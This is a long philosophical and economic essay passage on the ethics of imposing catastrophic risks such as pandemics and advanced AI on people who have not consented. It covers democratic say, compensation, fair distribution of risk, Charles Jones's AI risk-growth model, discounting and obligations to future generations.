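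Many people make the same errors about small probabilities. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate rare and dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes, and underestimate common ones, such as diabetes. Few voters would react very differently to a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic and a 1 in 10 million chance, although the expected deaths from the laboratory would be 100 a year in the first case and one a year in the second.

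Cremer and Kemp reply that such biases don't make the public indifferent to catastrophe. Citizens are often more risk-averse than their governments, and many experts complain that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. But too much caution can also cause deaths. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's nuclear phase-out was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because of air pollution from the coal plants that replaced some of the reactors.

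Experts usually understand the probabilities better than the public, but they may gain money, prestige or research funds from a project, and a company has an interest in finding its product safe. It therefore seems best to divide the work as a doctor and patient do. Experts would estimate the odds and explain how uncertain they are, and the public would decide how much risk the benefits are worth. This division is imperfect because experts' values influence which dangers they study, which is a good reason to include experts with different values and no stake in the result.

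### Who has a say over artificial intelligence

AI developers have been unusually frank about the possible danger. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece against the industry, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sees a 25% chance that AI might kill everyone, and that Elon Musk puts the figure at 20%. But Amodei gave his figure in 2025 as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Still, a developer who believes anything close to this is knowingly imposing an enormous risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

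Some employees have gone further than their employers. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind listed human extinction among the possible harms and wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They asked for the freedom to raise concerns publicly. In July 2026, staff asked in another letter for the means to pace AI development. Such letters give the public information it could hardly get otherwise, and the power to slow development would make it possible to act on a public decision. But employees don't represent the public, and if the industry chose a slower pace, the public would still not have made that decision.

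Outside experts also see a gap between those who control the risk and those who bear it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave developers and governing bodies most of the responsibility for reducing the risks. For 18 of the 24 risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% if nobody takes additional precautions. "Catastrophic" is a broad category here that includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If each life is valued at $10 million, the first threshold is a hundred times the second.

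Polls are at least a direct way to learn what the people who bear the risk think. In a Pew survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. But someone can be worried about a technology and still want it, so the survey isn't enough to establish Truthdig's conclusion that the public would probably end the development of more powerful AI if it could vote. A more relevant 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found that 64% of American adults thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it.

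Americans are about 4% of the world's people, and opinion differs greatly between countries. In Ipsos surveys cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of respondents in China saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39% in the United States. The questions were about AI in general, not the risk of catastrophe, but the results suggest that neither country's voters could speak for the other's, let alone for everyone else. Developers and governments also don't have to act on polls.

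On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures could make the companies safer, especially if the auditors are independent. However, the accord is voluntary and not legally binding. People in other countries have no influence over it, unlike American voters, who have some indirectly through their president.

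In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", which gives Americans an official to hold responsible. The New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk and heard from laboratory representatives and former employees. A hearing lets elected representatives question the people who create the risk, but a city council has little power over companies based elsewhere.

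Häggström asks for democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and he wrote in 2025 that none of this existed. He does not think every person needs a veto over AI. Such elections would be an improvement in the countries where the developers work, but they would leave out people elsewhere. A Swedish voter, for example, could choose a government that favours strict rules without affecting what OpenAI does in California.

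### A legal duty to regulate

International law might protect people who can't vote in the countries where AI developers are based. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty to regulate the existential risk from AI. They start from the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use scientific uncertainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

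The declaration concerns the environment, but treaties and courts have since applied the principle to chemicals, biotechnology and public health. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it has become a general principle of law that also covers AI. They combine the principle with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to take steps to protect people. A state would then have to act against a threat to human survival even if nobody can say how probable it is.

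The legal status of the precautionary principle is unsettled. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as a general principle. In 2011 an international tribunal observed that the precautionary approach was on its way to becoming customary law, but some scholars still confine it to the environment. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the principle can forbid both action and inaction, since regulation also has risks. A duty to do something about AI is therefore easier to defend than a duty to adopt any particular measure, such as a pause.

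People in other countries would also need a way to rely on this duty. The United Nations Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that a state must respect the right to life of people abroad if its activities affect them in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, has long denied that it owes such duties outside its territory. Even if it accepted them, people abroad could at most demand protection from the risk, and they would still have no vote on how much of it to accept.

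## Compensation and fair shares of risk and benefit

People who have no vote on a risk could still be paid for bearing it. Payment doesn't replace consent, but it can reach people in countries with no influence over the laboratory or AI company endangering them. Much depends on whether anyone has to pay and whether the money comes before or after the harm.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

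Cost-benefit analysis relies on a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, whether or not they do so. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept imported grain expensive. Repeal hurt landlords and benefited most other people. Kaldor thought economists could recommend it and leave politicians to decide whether to compensate the landlords.

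Suppose the laboratory's vaccine is worth 10 billion dollars a year, and all of that goes to the 80 million people in its home country. They gain 125 dollars each, while everyone in the world bears a risk valued at 12.5 cents. The laboratory passes the test easily, since the total risk is valued at only 1 billion dollars. It would pass just as easily if the owner kept the whole 10 billion. So passing the test doesn't mean that the people at risk are better off.

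Supporters of the test can reply that a country approves thousands of projects, and that someone who loses from one will probably gain from others. A government can also help the losers through taxes and benefits, which costs less than calculating the compensation due to each person from each project. This seems reasonable for roads and power lines within one country. It works less well for the laboratory, because no tax system covers the whole world and the same people may lose every time. Amartya Sen objected that such tests are redundant if the winners pay, since everyone has then visibly gained, and unconvincing if they don't, since the losers have no reason to care about compensation they never receive.

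### Paying before the harm or after it

If the owner does have to pay, she can compensate everyone for being exposed to the risk or only the victims for the harm. Compensating everyone costs her 1 billion dollars a year. Compensating only the victims costs her nothing in almost every year, but after an accident she would owe 100 trillion dollars, which she doesn't have.

Robert Nozick examined both kinds of payment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He first asked why people may not do whatever they like to one another as long as they compensate the victims afterwards. Part of his answer is that people would live in fear. If anyone could break a stranger's arm for a fixed price, people would be afraid even if they knew they would be paid, and those whose arms were never broken would receive nothing for their fear. Someone who worries about a pandemic for years and never falls ill would also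 receive nothing.

Nozick also noticed that full compensation only returns people to where they started. Suppose the laboratory pays everyone 12.5 cents, exactly enough to compensate them for the danger. Its vaccine is worth 10 billion dollars, so the owner keeps a surplus of 9 billion after compensation, and the people she endangered get none of it. In an ordinary sale, both sides gain because the seller can refuse a price that merely covers her costs, but people who cannot refuse a risk lack this bargaining power.

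These arguments seem to favour asking permission first, but Nozick recognised that nobody could ask permission for every small risk. A society could instead forbid some risky acts, but he thought it would owe something to the people it restricted. For example, if a man with epilepsy is forbidden to drive because he could have a seizure at the wheel, the people who become safer should compensate him, perhaps by paying for taxis, whereas they owe nothing to someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on his neighbours.

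Nozick separated the two cases by asking whether an activity is a normal and important part of people's lives, though he admitted that he had no precise theory of this. The answer also depends on how the activity is described. Building an AI system that could endanger everyone is not an ordinary occupation, but a company banned from doing it would naturally prefer to describe its work as writing software, which is. The principle explains why a government that closes a dangerous business might sometimes owe the owner money, but it gives little help in deciding what the owner owes while the business is open.

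Payment after the event also cannot compensate people who died in it. Their families can receive money after an ordinary accident, and most of those relatives would still be alive to claim it after the laboratory's accident. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay compensation or receive it.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) recommend a "Risk Compensation Principle". Policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people exposed to a risk of harm, especially when full compensation for the harm itself would be impossible because the victim would be dead or the injurer couldn't afford it. Their example is a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of artificial intelligence but would bear the same risk as everyone else if someone built a superintelligent system.

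Charging people for the risks they create without paying them for the benefits they give away can be worse than doing neither. Suppose a laboratory's owner can sell a vaccine for only 500 million dollars, although it is worth 10 billion to the people who use it. If she has to pay 1 billion for the danger her laboratory creates, she will close it, and the world will lose a net benefit of 9 billion. A government could avoid this by also paying her for the external benefits.

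A version of payment for exposure might be practical for pollution. Maria Paola Ferretti, in *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation*, suggests that polluters pay a levy in advance for the health risks they impose. She accepts that a risk may not by itself lower the welfare of the people exposed to it, but argues that it worsens their prospects in life. For example, they are more likely to become ill, and their homes may lose value. The levy would be meant to improve those prospects rather than restore a previous level of welfare.

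Such a levy compensates people while they are alive, without requiring them to prove in court which factory made them ill. The laboratory's owner could pay 10 million dollars a year to a country of 80 million people. Sending each person 12.5 cents would be absurd, but the country might spend the money on hospitals or disease surveillance.

A levy that pays people for their exposure to a risk doesn't provide for the victims of a very large accident. The family of someone who dies in the accident has already received its 12.5 cents and is owed nothing more. Life insurance bought with that money couldn't be relied on to support the survivors, because life insurers face the same correlated risk as liability insurers and many would fail together.

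### Pricing lives by income

The size of the payment depends on whose lives are at risk. So far, every expected death has counted for 10 million dollars, but values based on what people would pay are lower for the poor. If half the laboratory's 100 expected victims count for 10 million dollars and half for 1 million, its external cost is

50 × 10 million + 50 × 1 million = 550 million dollars a year,

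instead of 1 billion. The laboratory is as dangerous as before, but the owner's tax falls by 45%.

These values also affect where the danger goes. Suppose the plant earns 200 million dollars a year and its smoke stays over one town. The tax on 100 deaths would be 1 billion dollars in a rich town, so the plant would close, but only 100 million in a poor one, where it would still make a profit. A filter that halved the deaths for 200 million dollars a year would save 500 million dollars in tax in the rich town and 50 million in the poor one, so it would be worth buying only in the rich town.

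Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a memo in 1991 that followed this reasoning and recommended moving polluting industries to poor countries. He later described it as ironic. The issue returned when economists working on the 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued deaths in rich countries far more highly than deaths in poor ones, and some governments protested.

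A serious argument for lower values is that using them respects what poor people would choose. Suppose each resident of a town would pay at most 10 dollars to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, which implies 1 million dollars per statistical life. If the government makes each of them pay 100 dollars to avoid it, they lose 90 dollars that they would rather have spent on food or school fees. A poor country that copied a rich country's safety standards could cause more deaths than it prevented if it paid for them by cutting spending on clinics.

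But this defence applies when the people at risk pay for the protection and keep the savings if they go without it. In a risk externality, the savings go to somebody else. The plant's owner saves 150 million dollars by not buying the filter, and the residents gain nothing unless they receive a payment. Their low valuation also reflects how little money they have, since a mother who can spare only 10 dollars for her safety cares no less about living than one who can spare 100.

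The environmental justice movement, which grew out of American protests in the 1980s against placing toxic waste in poor and Black communities, objects to risk falling more heavily on the poor. Natalie Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, cites a study from the 1970s that found more pollution in American cities where incomes were lower. She also notes that coastal flooding in the United Kingdom threatens deprived communities more, partly because many of them are declining ports and resorts. Cheap land attracts both factories and poor tenants, so such patterns don't prove that anyone chose a site because its residents were poor. Pricing lives by income would give companies a reason to choose sites that way.

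American agencies generally use one value of a statistical life for all Americans, whatever their income. The fairest approach probably depends on who pays. When a community spends its own money on its safety, its own valuation is a sensible guide. A company that endangers other people should pay the same for each of them.

### Fairness between two people

Even if all lives are valued equally, risks can be divided unfairly. Suppose a hazard threatens Beth and Carl, and a government must choose between two policies. Under the first, Beth dies for certain and Carl is safe. Under the second, each has an independent 1 in 2 chance of dying. Each policy has one expected death. The second seems fairer because it doesn't put the whole burden on Beth, but it carries a 1 in 4 chance that both die.

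Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that this is a general conflict. Suppose the government judges policies only by the number of deaths, and *h(n)* is how bad it considers *n* deaths, with *h(0)* equal to zero. The second policy has a 1 in 2 chance of exactly one death and a 1 in 4 chance of two. The government therefore prefers it only if

½h(1) + ¼h(2) < h(1),

which simplifies to h(2) < 2h(1). Two deaths must be less than twice as bad as one. If the first death counts as 10 and the second adds 8, the second policy scores 9.5 against 10 for the first, and the government chooses it. But someone who especially wants to avoid catastrophes thinks each further death is worse than the one before. If the second death adds 12, the score rises to 10.5 and the government lets Beth die. On Keeney's assumptions, a government can't favour an equal division of risk and also be averse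 to catastrophes.

Under a third policy, the government would toss a coin to decide which of them dies. Each would again have a 50% risk, but exactly one would die. Under a fourth policy, the government would toss a coin to decide whether both die or both live, which would also give them equal risks.

| Policy | Beth's risk | Carl's risk | Chance that both die | Chance that they share the same fate |
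|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth dies | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent risks | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| A coin decides who dies | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| A coin decides whether both die | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The third policy, tossing a coin, divides the risk equally with no chance that both people die. In Keeney's framework, though, it is no better than letting Beth die, because exactly one person dies either way. That seems to be a fault in the framework, because the coin toss is fairer and a government that looks only at the number of deaths would overlook this.

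Broome (1982) made this kind of objection in *Equity in Risk Bearing*. He found that the utility functions Keeney used are incompatible with valuing fairness, and that they led Keeney to a false conclusion about risk. In standard expected utility theory, if Beth's death and Carl's death are equally bad, a coin toss between them is just as bad as either, so the fairness of the toss can't make it better. One solution is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "Beth dies after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "Beth dies because the government picked her". A government could then prefer the coin toss for its fairness and still be averse to catastrophes.

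The imaginary plant and laboratory support Broome. Both expose everyone to a yearly risk of 1 in 80 million, so they divide the risk equally fairly. But a government that considered each further death less bad than the one before would prefer the laboratory, because its deaths are much more concentrated. The government would be using an attitude it adopted for the sake of fairness to choose between two equally fair risks.

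Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, separated the equity of the process from the equity of the resulting deaths. Tossing a coin to decide which of two people dies is a fair process, but it leaves one dead and the other alive. If the coin instead decides whether both die, they always share the same fate, but there is a 50% chance that both are killed. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, examined six possible requirements of equity for two people and worked out which of them can be satisfied together. Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating life or death prospects*, found that both kinds of equity are easier to satisfy when the only outcomes are life and death than when people can end up with many different levels of welfare.

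Valuing equal chances has its own difficulty, which Fleurbaey mentions in *Assessing risky social situations*. Once the coin has picked Carl, he faces certain death and Beth is safe, so their chances are unequal again. The value of equal chances would then seem to justify a new toss, and another after that. The natural reply is that Carl had his fair chance in the first toss, but then fairness depends on what happened earlier and not only on the chances people face now.

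Fairness can also conflict with saving more lives. Broome's *Kamm on fairness* (1998) considers a rescuer who can save either five people or one. Broome thinks tossing a coin would be the only fair way to choose, but that the rescuer should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. By the same reasoning, an equal division of risk could be worth giving up if it made a catastrophe much more likely.

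Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, compared the certain loss of one unidentified person among *N* with independent risks of 1/*N* for everybody. Their results suggested that a majority preferred the certain loss and were averse to catastrophe. Later studies have been mixed, with more counting against such an aversion than for it. We can also learn little about fairness from the comparison, since everyone's risk is 1/*N* either way.

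### Equal exposure and unequal shares

Extinction would divide the harm equally, like the policy in which a coin decides whether both people die, but that equality hardly counts in its favour. *Risk and Distributive Justice* (Ferretti, 2010) refers to the sociologist Ulrich Beck's idea that global dangers such as nuclear accidents and climate change have an equalising effect because they threaten everyone.

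Natalie Jones's account of climate change shows how misleading this can be for disasters short of extinction. The United States produced about 25% of all carbon dioxide emissions between 1751 and 2017, and Africa about 3%. Between 1990 and 2015, the richest tenth of the world's population was responsible for 52% of emissions and the poorest half for 7%. The poorest countries tend to be the most vulnerable to the damage. They also have less money for protection, and in 2018 developing countries spent on average more than 10% of government revenue on repaying debt. Even within rich countries, protection can depend on wealth. During the California wildfires of 2018 to 2020, private firefighters defended the homes of some very rich people.

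Jones criticises researchers who describe climate change simply as the sum of everyone's choices, because this hides who caused the problem and who suffers from it. She also argues that climate negotiations led to 30 years of disagreement because rich countries, particularly the United States, treated fairness as an obstacle, and poorer countries refused to accept emission cuts without help. She thinks governments could avoid repeating this with newer dangers if they considered fairness from the start.

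Her evidence comes from climate change, and she says that other catastrophic risks need similar research. Her argument probably applies well to pandemics. A virus from the laboratory could infect anyone, but people with good hospitals and early vaccines would be much more likely to survive. It applies less well to a sudden extinction, which money would not help anyone escape. The benefits of taking that risk could still be unequal, because the owners of AI companies could become enormously rich if all goes well, while the girl in Azerbaijan would bear the same risk and might gain very little.

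Ferretti proposes treating risk as a burden of cooperation. People who live and work together produce benefits, such as electricity, and burdens, such as taxes, and she counts the danger from new technologies as another burden to share fairly. She calls this approach non-welfarist because it doesn't measure the burden by how much worse off people are or feel. This avoids the problem with income, since a poor person's share of the danger wouldn't become acceptable just because she would take less money for it. Wong (2014) similarly argues in *Distributive Justice, Geoengineering and Risks* that debates about justice in geoengineering should be about the distribution of risks, not outcomes. If cooling the planet put a country's monsoon at risk, that country would then have a complaint even if the rain came as usual.

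It is easy to imagine regions sharing the burden of waste dumps fairly by taking turns. People can't take turns bearing the risk of extinction, and a rich person can't be given a double share of it. If that burden is indivisible, fairness has to come from how we divide other things, such as the profits, the medicines and the cost of safety measures. It is also unclear what the girl owes or is owed as a member of a cooperative scheme if she has no contact with the AI industry. Ferretti's idea would give her a stronger claim if bearing the risk counted as a contribution, but she never agreed to contribute.

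Offering her access to the technology might not settle the matter either. Ferretti points out that a person can ignore an opportunity, but a risk affects her whatever she does. A girl without a computer gains little from an AI tutor but still bears her share of the risk.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how great a risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. (He says plainly that he made these numbers up to illustrate the trade-off.) Society chooses how long to use it. One more year is worthwhile as long as

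yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. Jones estimates that the average American consumes about 40,000 dollars a year and values a year of life at about six times that amount. With a 1% risk, the left side is 6%, which is less than 10%, so society should start. It should stop when people have become so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their consumption.

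How long society should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another dollar to her, and if γ is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. With γ at 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times as rich and there would have been a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%.

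In a second model, the danger comes all at once, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. Successful AI might also halve the death rate, raising the average lifespan to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
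|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unlimited wealth adds little when γ is 2 or more. On the scale Jones uses for γ = 2, a year of the average American's life has a value of 6, and a year with infinite consumption has a value of only 7. Doubling people's lifespans adds more, because it gives them twice as long to enjoy everything else. Someone who risks death to live longer is also risking years of life to gain years of life.

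These calculations add up everyone's welfare and assume that everyone shares in the growth. They also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, so they leave out any aversion to catastrophe.

The assumption about growth matters most for the people who gain little. The condition in the first model can also be applied to one person at a time, using her own growth in consumption. With γ at 2, it gives the following limits on the yearly risk of extinction she should accept:

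| Her consumption | Value of a year of life | If she gets 10% growth | If she gets 2% growth | If she gets none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $50,000 | 4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| $40,000 | $240,000 | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| $80,000 | $1.04 million | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0% |

Jones observes that poorer people would be more willing to risk their lives for higher living standards, and the rows of the table show this. The columns show that a person's share of the growth matters just as much. Someone with 20,000 dollars should accept a 4% risk if she gets the full growth, but only a fifth of that risk if she gets a fifth of the growth. Poverty can't be a reason to accept a risk when the gains go to someone else. Likewise, if AI doubles lifespans only in rich countries, longer life gives people elsewhere no reason to accept a 29% risk.

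The model also becomes unreliable for the very poor. With γ at 2, it assigns no value to a year of life at one seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700, and a negative value below that. Many people live on less and clearly want to go on living. Jones chose his numbers to fit the average American, so we can't use them to determine what risk would be acceptable to a farmer in Malawi. His results are best read as showing that the risk a society would accept depends heavily on who gets the money and medicine.

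### Does exposure earn a share?

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies. They base this claim mainly on human rights, the good that sharing would do, the unfairness of being born in a poor country, the shared knowledge behind every invention, and injustice in the world economy. They also list several arguments without developing them. One is that advanced technologies often expose many people to risk, and those people may be owed compensation or payment.

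A full version of this argument would need three premises: that the technology endangers people without their agreement, that anyone who endangers others for gain owes them something for the exposure even if no harm follows, and that the right compensation is a share of the technology's benefits instead of a fixed sum. Bostrom and colleagues accept something close to this when they say that fairness requires giving the girl in Azerbaijan a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well.

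Whether the first premise is true depends on the facts, and if a technology endangers no outsiders, they have no claim under this argument. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe how the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in seventeenth-century London, invented obstetric forceps and kept them secret for over a century. Many mothers and babies must have died as a result. Those mothers and babies had a very strong claim to the forceps, but it had nothing to do with exposure to risk. Where people expose one another to similar dangers, as drivers do, what they owe one another may also roughly cancel out.

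The second premise is more controversial, because philosophers disagree about whether exposing people to a risk wrongs them if no harm results. Even those who think it doesn't could support charging developers to make them careful. That would justify the charge without showing that the money belongs to the people at risk, and a government could spend it on safety research instead.

The premise about sharing is perhaps the weakest. Payment for exposure should depend on the size of the risk, not on how profitable the technology is. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, each person is owed 10 dollars for a 1 in a million chance of extinction and 100,000 dollars for a 1 in 100 chance. Worldwide, that is 80 billion dollars for the smaller risk and 800 trillion for the larger, which is several times what the world produces in a year. Even the larger figure may be too low, since people usually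 want disproportionately more for a large risk than for a small one. If the risk turned out to be tiny, a company could make trillions and owe people almost nothing for exposing them to it.

Nozick's point about bargaining offers a better argument for giving people a share of the gains. People who could refuse a risk would ask for part of the gains, not just compensation for the danger. If giving everyone a veto is impractical, a share of the profits could replace what they would have negotiated, without letting individuals hold out for more. But it is hard to say how large the share should be, because no real negotiation takes place.

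Developers can reply that they did the work and risked their own money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than others and that rewards encourage invention. They reject only the claim that inventors may keep all the benefits. They leave open how everyone should benefit, whether through cheap products, free access or a fund such as the proposed "Windfall Trust", which would redirect part of the returns from advanced AI to people everywhere. Markets have already spread some AI products widely, and people who use them every day may already have received part of the compensation they are owed. But about 2 billion people don't have internet access and would need to be compensated in another way.

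Sharing could become much cheaper if AI makes the world very rich. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that giving every person 40,000 dollars a year would take 5% of the world's income if the economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. The economy would need to double only about six times to get there, though this would take some 200 years at the pace of the past century. Sharing would then cost the rich so little that they could hardly object. But without a binding commitment, people would be taking the risk now in return for a promise that might be broken.

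Even a reliable promise to share future benefits is worth nothing if the technology causes extinction, so the benefits if people survive have to be large enough to make up for that risk. In Charles Jones's model, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) of 3, even unlimited consumption doesn't justify a one-time extinction risk above 2.6%. Above that level, people would be worse off in expectation even if the developer shared all the wealth with everyone, unless the technology also gave them much longer lives.

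## Risks borne by future generations

Someone born in 2226 can't refuse a risk that people take today, ask to be paid for accepting it or vote against the government that allows it. By the time the risk causes harm, the company responsible will probably have closed, and no insurer will sell a policy now to someone who doesn't exist yet. Future people lack all of these protections, whereas foreigners and children lack only some. Human extinction would also prevent future people from ever being born.

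### What discounting does

Cost-benefit analysis counts future people, but it usually applies a discount, which gives a harm less weight the later it occurs. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death 200 years from now counts for 1/1.03²⁰⁰, or about 1/369, of a death today. An accident that killed 10 million people 200 years from now would count for as much as one that killed about 27,000 today. If everyone in a world of 8 billion died 1,000 years from now, their deaths together would count for about 1/860 of one death today.

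Economists often build the rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician of the 1920s:

r = δ + ηg.

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer (Charles Jones calls it γ). δ covers both uncertainty about whether anyone will be alive to suffer the harm and giving later harms less weight simply because they come later. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government used a rate of about 1.4%, while Nordhaus's model at the time started at about 5.5%. If both rates stayed constant, a dollar of damage 200 years from now would count for 1/16 of a dollar at Stern's rate and 1/45,000 at Nordhaus's.

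If future people will be richer, that is a reason to discount their financial losses but not their deaths, since a death is no less bad for someone who is rich. At 2% annual growth, people in 200 years will be about 52 times as rich, and it would be odd to make a poor farmer pay today to save them a small expense. The value of a statistical life tends to rise with income. If it rose by 2% a year, then at a 3% discount rate a death in 200 years would count for about 1/7 as much as one today, instead of 1/369. The argument from greater wealth also assumes that growth continues, which a catastrophe could prevent.

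A related argument for spending less now on preventing distant deaths is that money can earn interest. If $27,000 grows to $10 million in 200 years, spending more than $27,000 now to prevent a death then may seem wasteful. The argument holds only if someone sets the money aside and every government leaves it alone for those 200 years, and even then the fund could not compensate the person who died.

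Discounting for uncertainty is a way of calculating expected harm. A future radiation leak might do no harm if cancer is curable by then or humanity is already extinct. Stern assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, so a death in 200 years still counts for 82% as much as a death today. But a fixed yearly rate is crude, because some harms become more likely over time, such as leaks from corroding waste containers.

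Uncertainty about the discount rate is a reason to give future people more weight. Weitzman showed in 1998 that one should average the discounted values, not the rates. If 1% and 5% seem equally likely to be right, a death in 200 years counts for about 1/15 of a death today, the average of about 1/7 and 1/17,000. That is twenty-five times as much as at the average rate of 3%. Partly for this reason, the British Treasury tells officials to use a rate that starts at 3.5% and falls to 1% for effects more than 300 years away.

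Discounting future harms only because they come later is the hardest kind of discounting to defend. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" in 1928. Its defenders argue that people are impatient and that governments should respect what citizens want. They also worry that if thousands of later generations count equally, the present one will have to give up nearly everything for them. But an impatient person gives up only her own later pleasure, while a government that discounts deaths gives up other people's lives. People may also care more about their own children than about distant descendants, but that gives them no reason to prefer a stranger today to a stranger in 2226. The worry about sacrifice is more serious, but it seems better to limit what anyone must give up than to give later deaths less weight.

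### People who owe their existence to the risk

Even at a discount rate of zero, it is unclear whether a risky technology wrongs the people it later kills. Derek Parfit explained why in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an example about nuclear waste. A community chooses a risky energy policy over a safe one because the risky one raises living standards for a century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation from the buried waste, and thousands of people get a disease that has no symptoms until it kills them at about age 40.

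Under the safe policy, people would have taken different jobs and met different partners. Even couples who would have met anyway would have conceived at different moments and had different children. After a few centuries, practically nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. (Parfit asks how many of his readers would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.)

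The victims have short lives that are still worth living, and without the risky policy they would never have existed. The policy therefore did not make them worse off. If an act can wrong people only by making them worse off, the policy wronged none of them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It also undermines Morgan-Knapp's rule that people may reject an activity from which they can expect to lose, because the victims did not lose by the policy.

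The non-identity problem doesn't arise for people who are already alive, or for children whose conception the technology did not affect. Most victims of a pandemic next year could object that it made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. But a transformative technology changes so many lives that within a few generations it will have influenced who is born almost everywhere.

Parfit's reply is to compare outcomes instead of asking who was harmed. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would otherwise have lived. On this view, the risky policy is worse because some people die at 40 where others would have lived to 80. This seems right, but it means giving up the idea that every wrong has a victim. The principle also doesn't cover policies that lead to different numbers of people. Ranking outcomes by total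 welfare would cover those cases, but Parfit showed that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could then be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

Other philosophers think the policy does have victims. James Woodward gave the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still wronged him. Similarly, people might have a right not to get a fatal disease from somebody else's waste, even if they would not exist without the waste. Parfit considered the objection that they might be glad to be alive and waive this right. Some probably would, but the community can't ask them before it buries the waste.

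Elizabeth Harman rejects the comparison in a different way. She holds that an act harms someone if it causes them pain, disease or early death, whether or not they would otherwise have been better off. But having any child leads to some pain and eventually to a death. Harman allows that benefits can justify such harms, unless another choice would have given similar benefits to other people without the harms. This condition rules out Parfit's risky policy but permits ordinary parenthood.

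These replies all support avoiding the risky policy, though on Parfit's no one has a complaint against it. A later failure can also wrong people who already exist by making them worse off, for example if officials in 2400 discover a leak and don't warn the neighbours.

### Whether extinction wrongs anyone

Extinction poses a particular problem for contractualism, which asks what individuals could reasonably reject, because no badly-off future people would exist to complain. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2020), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, which concern existing people.

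On this view, an owner whose pathogen killed everyone would gravely wrong 8 billion people. If the pathogen instead made everyone infertile, people who wanted children would have a complaint, and so would those who despaired at seeing their society die out. But if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody minded, humanity would end without anyone being wronged.

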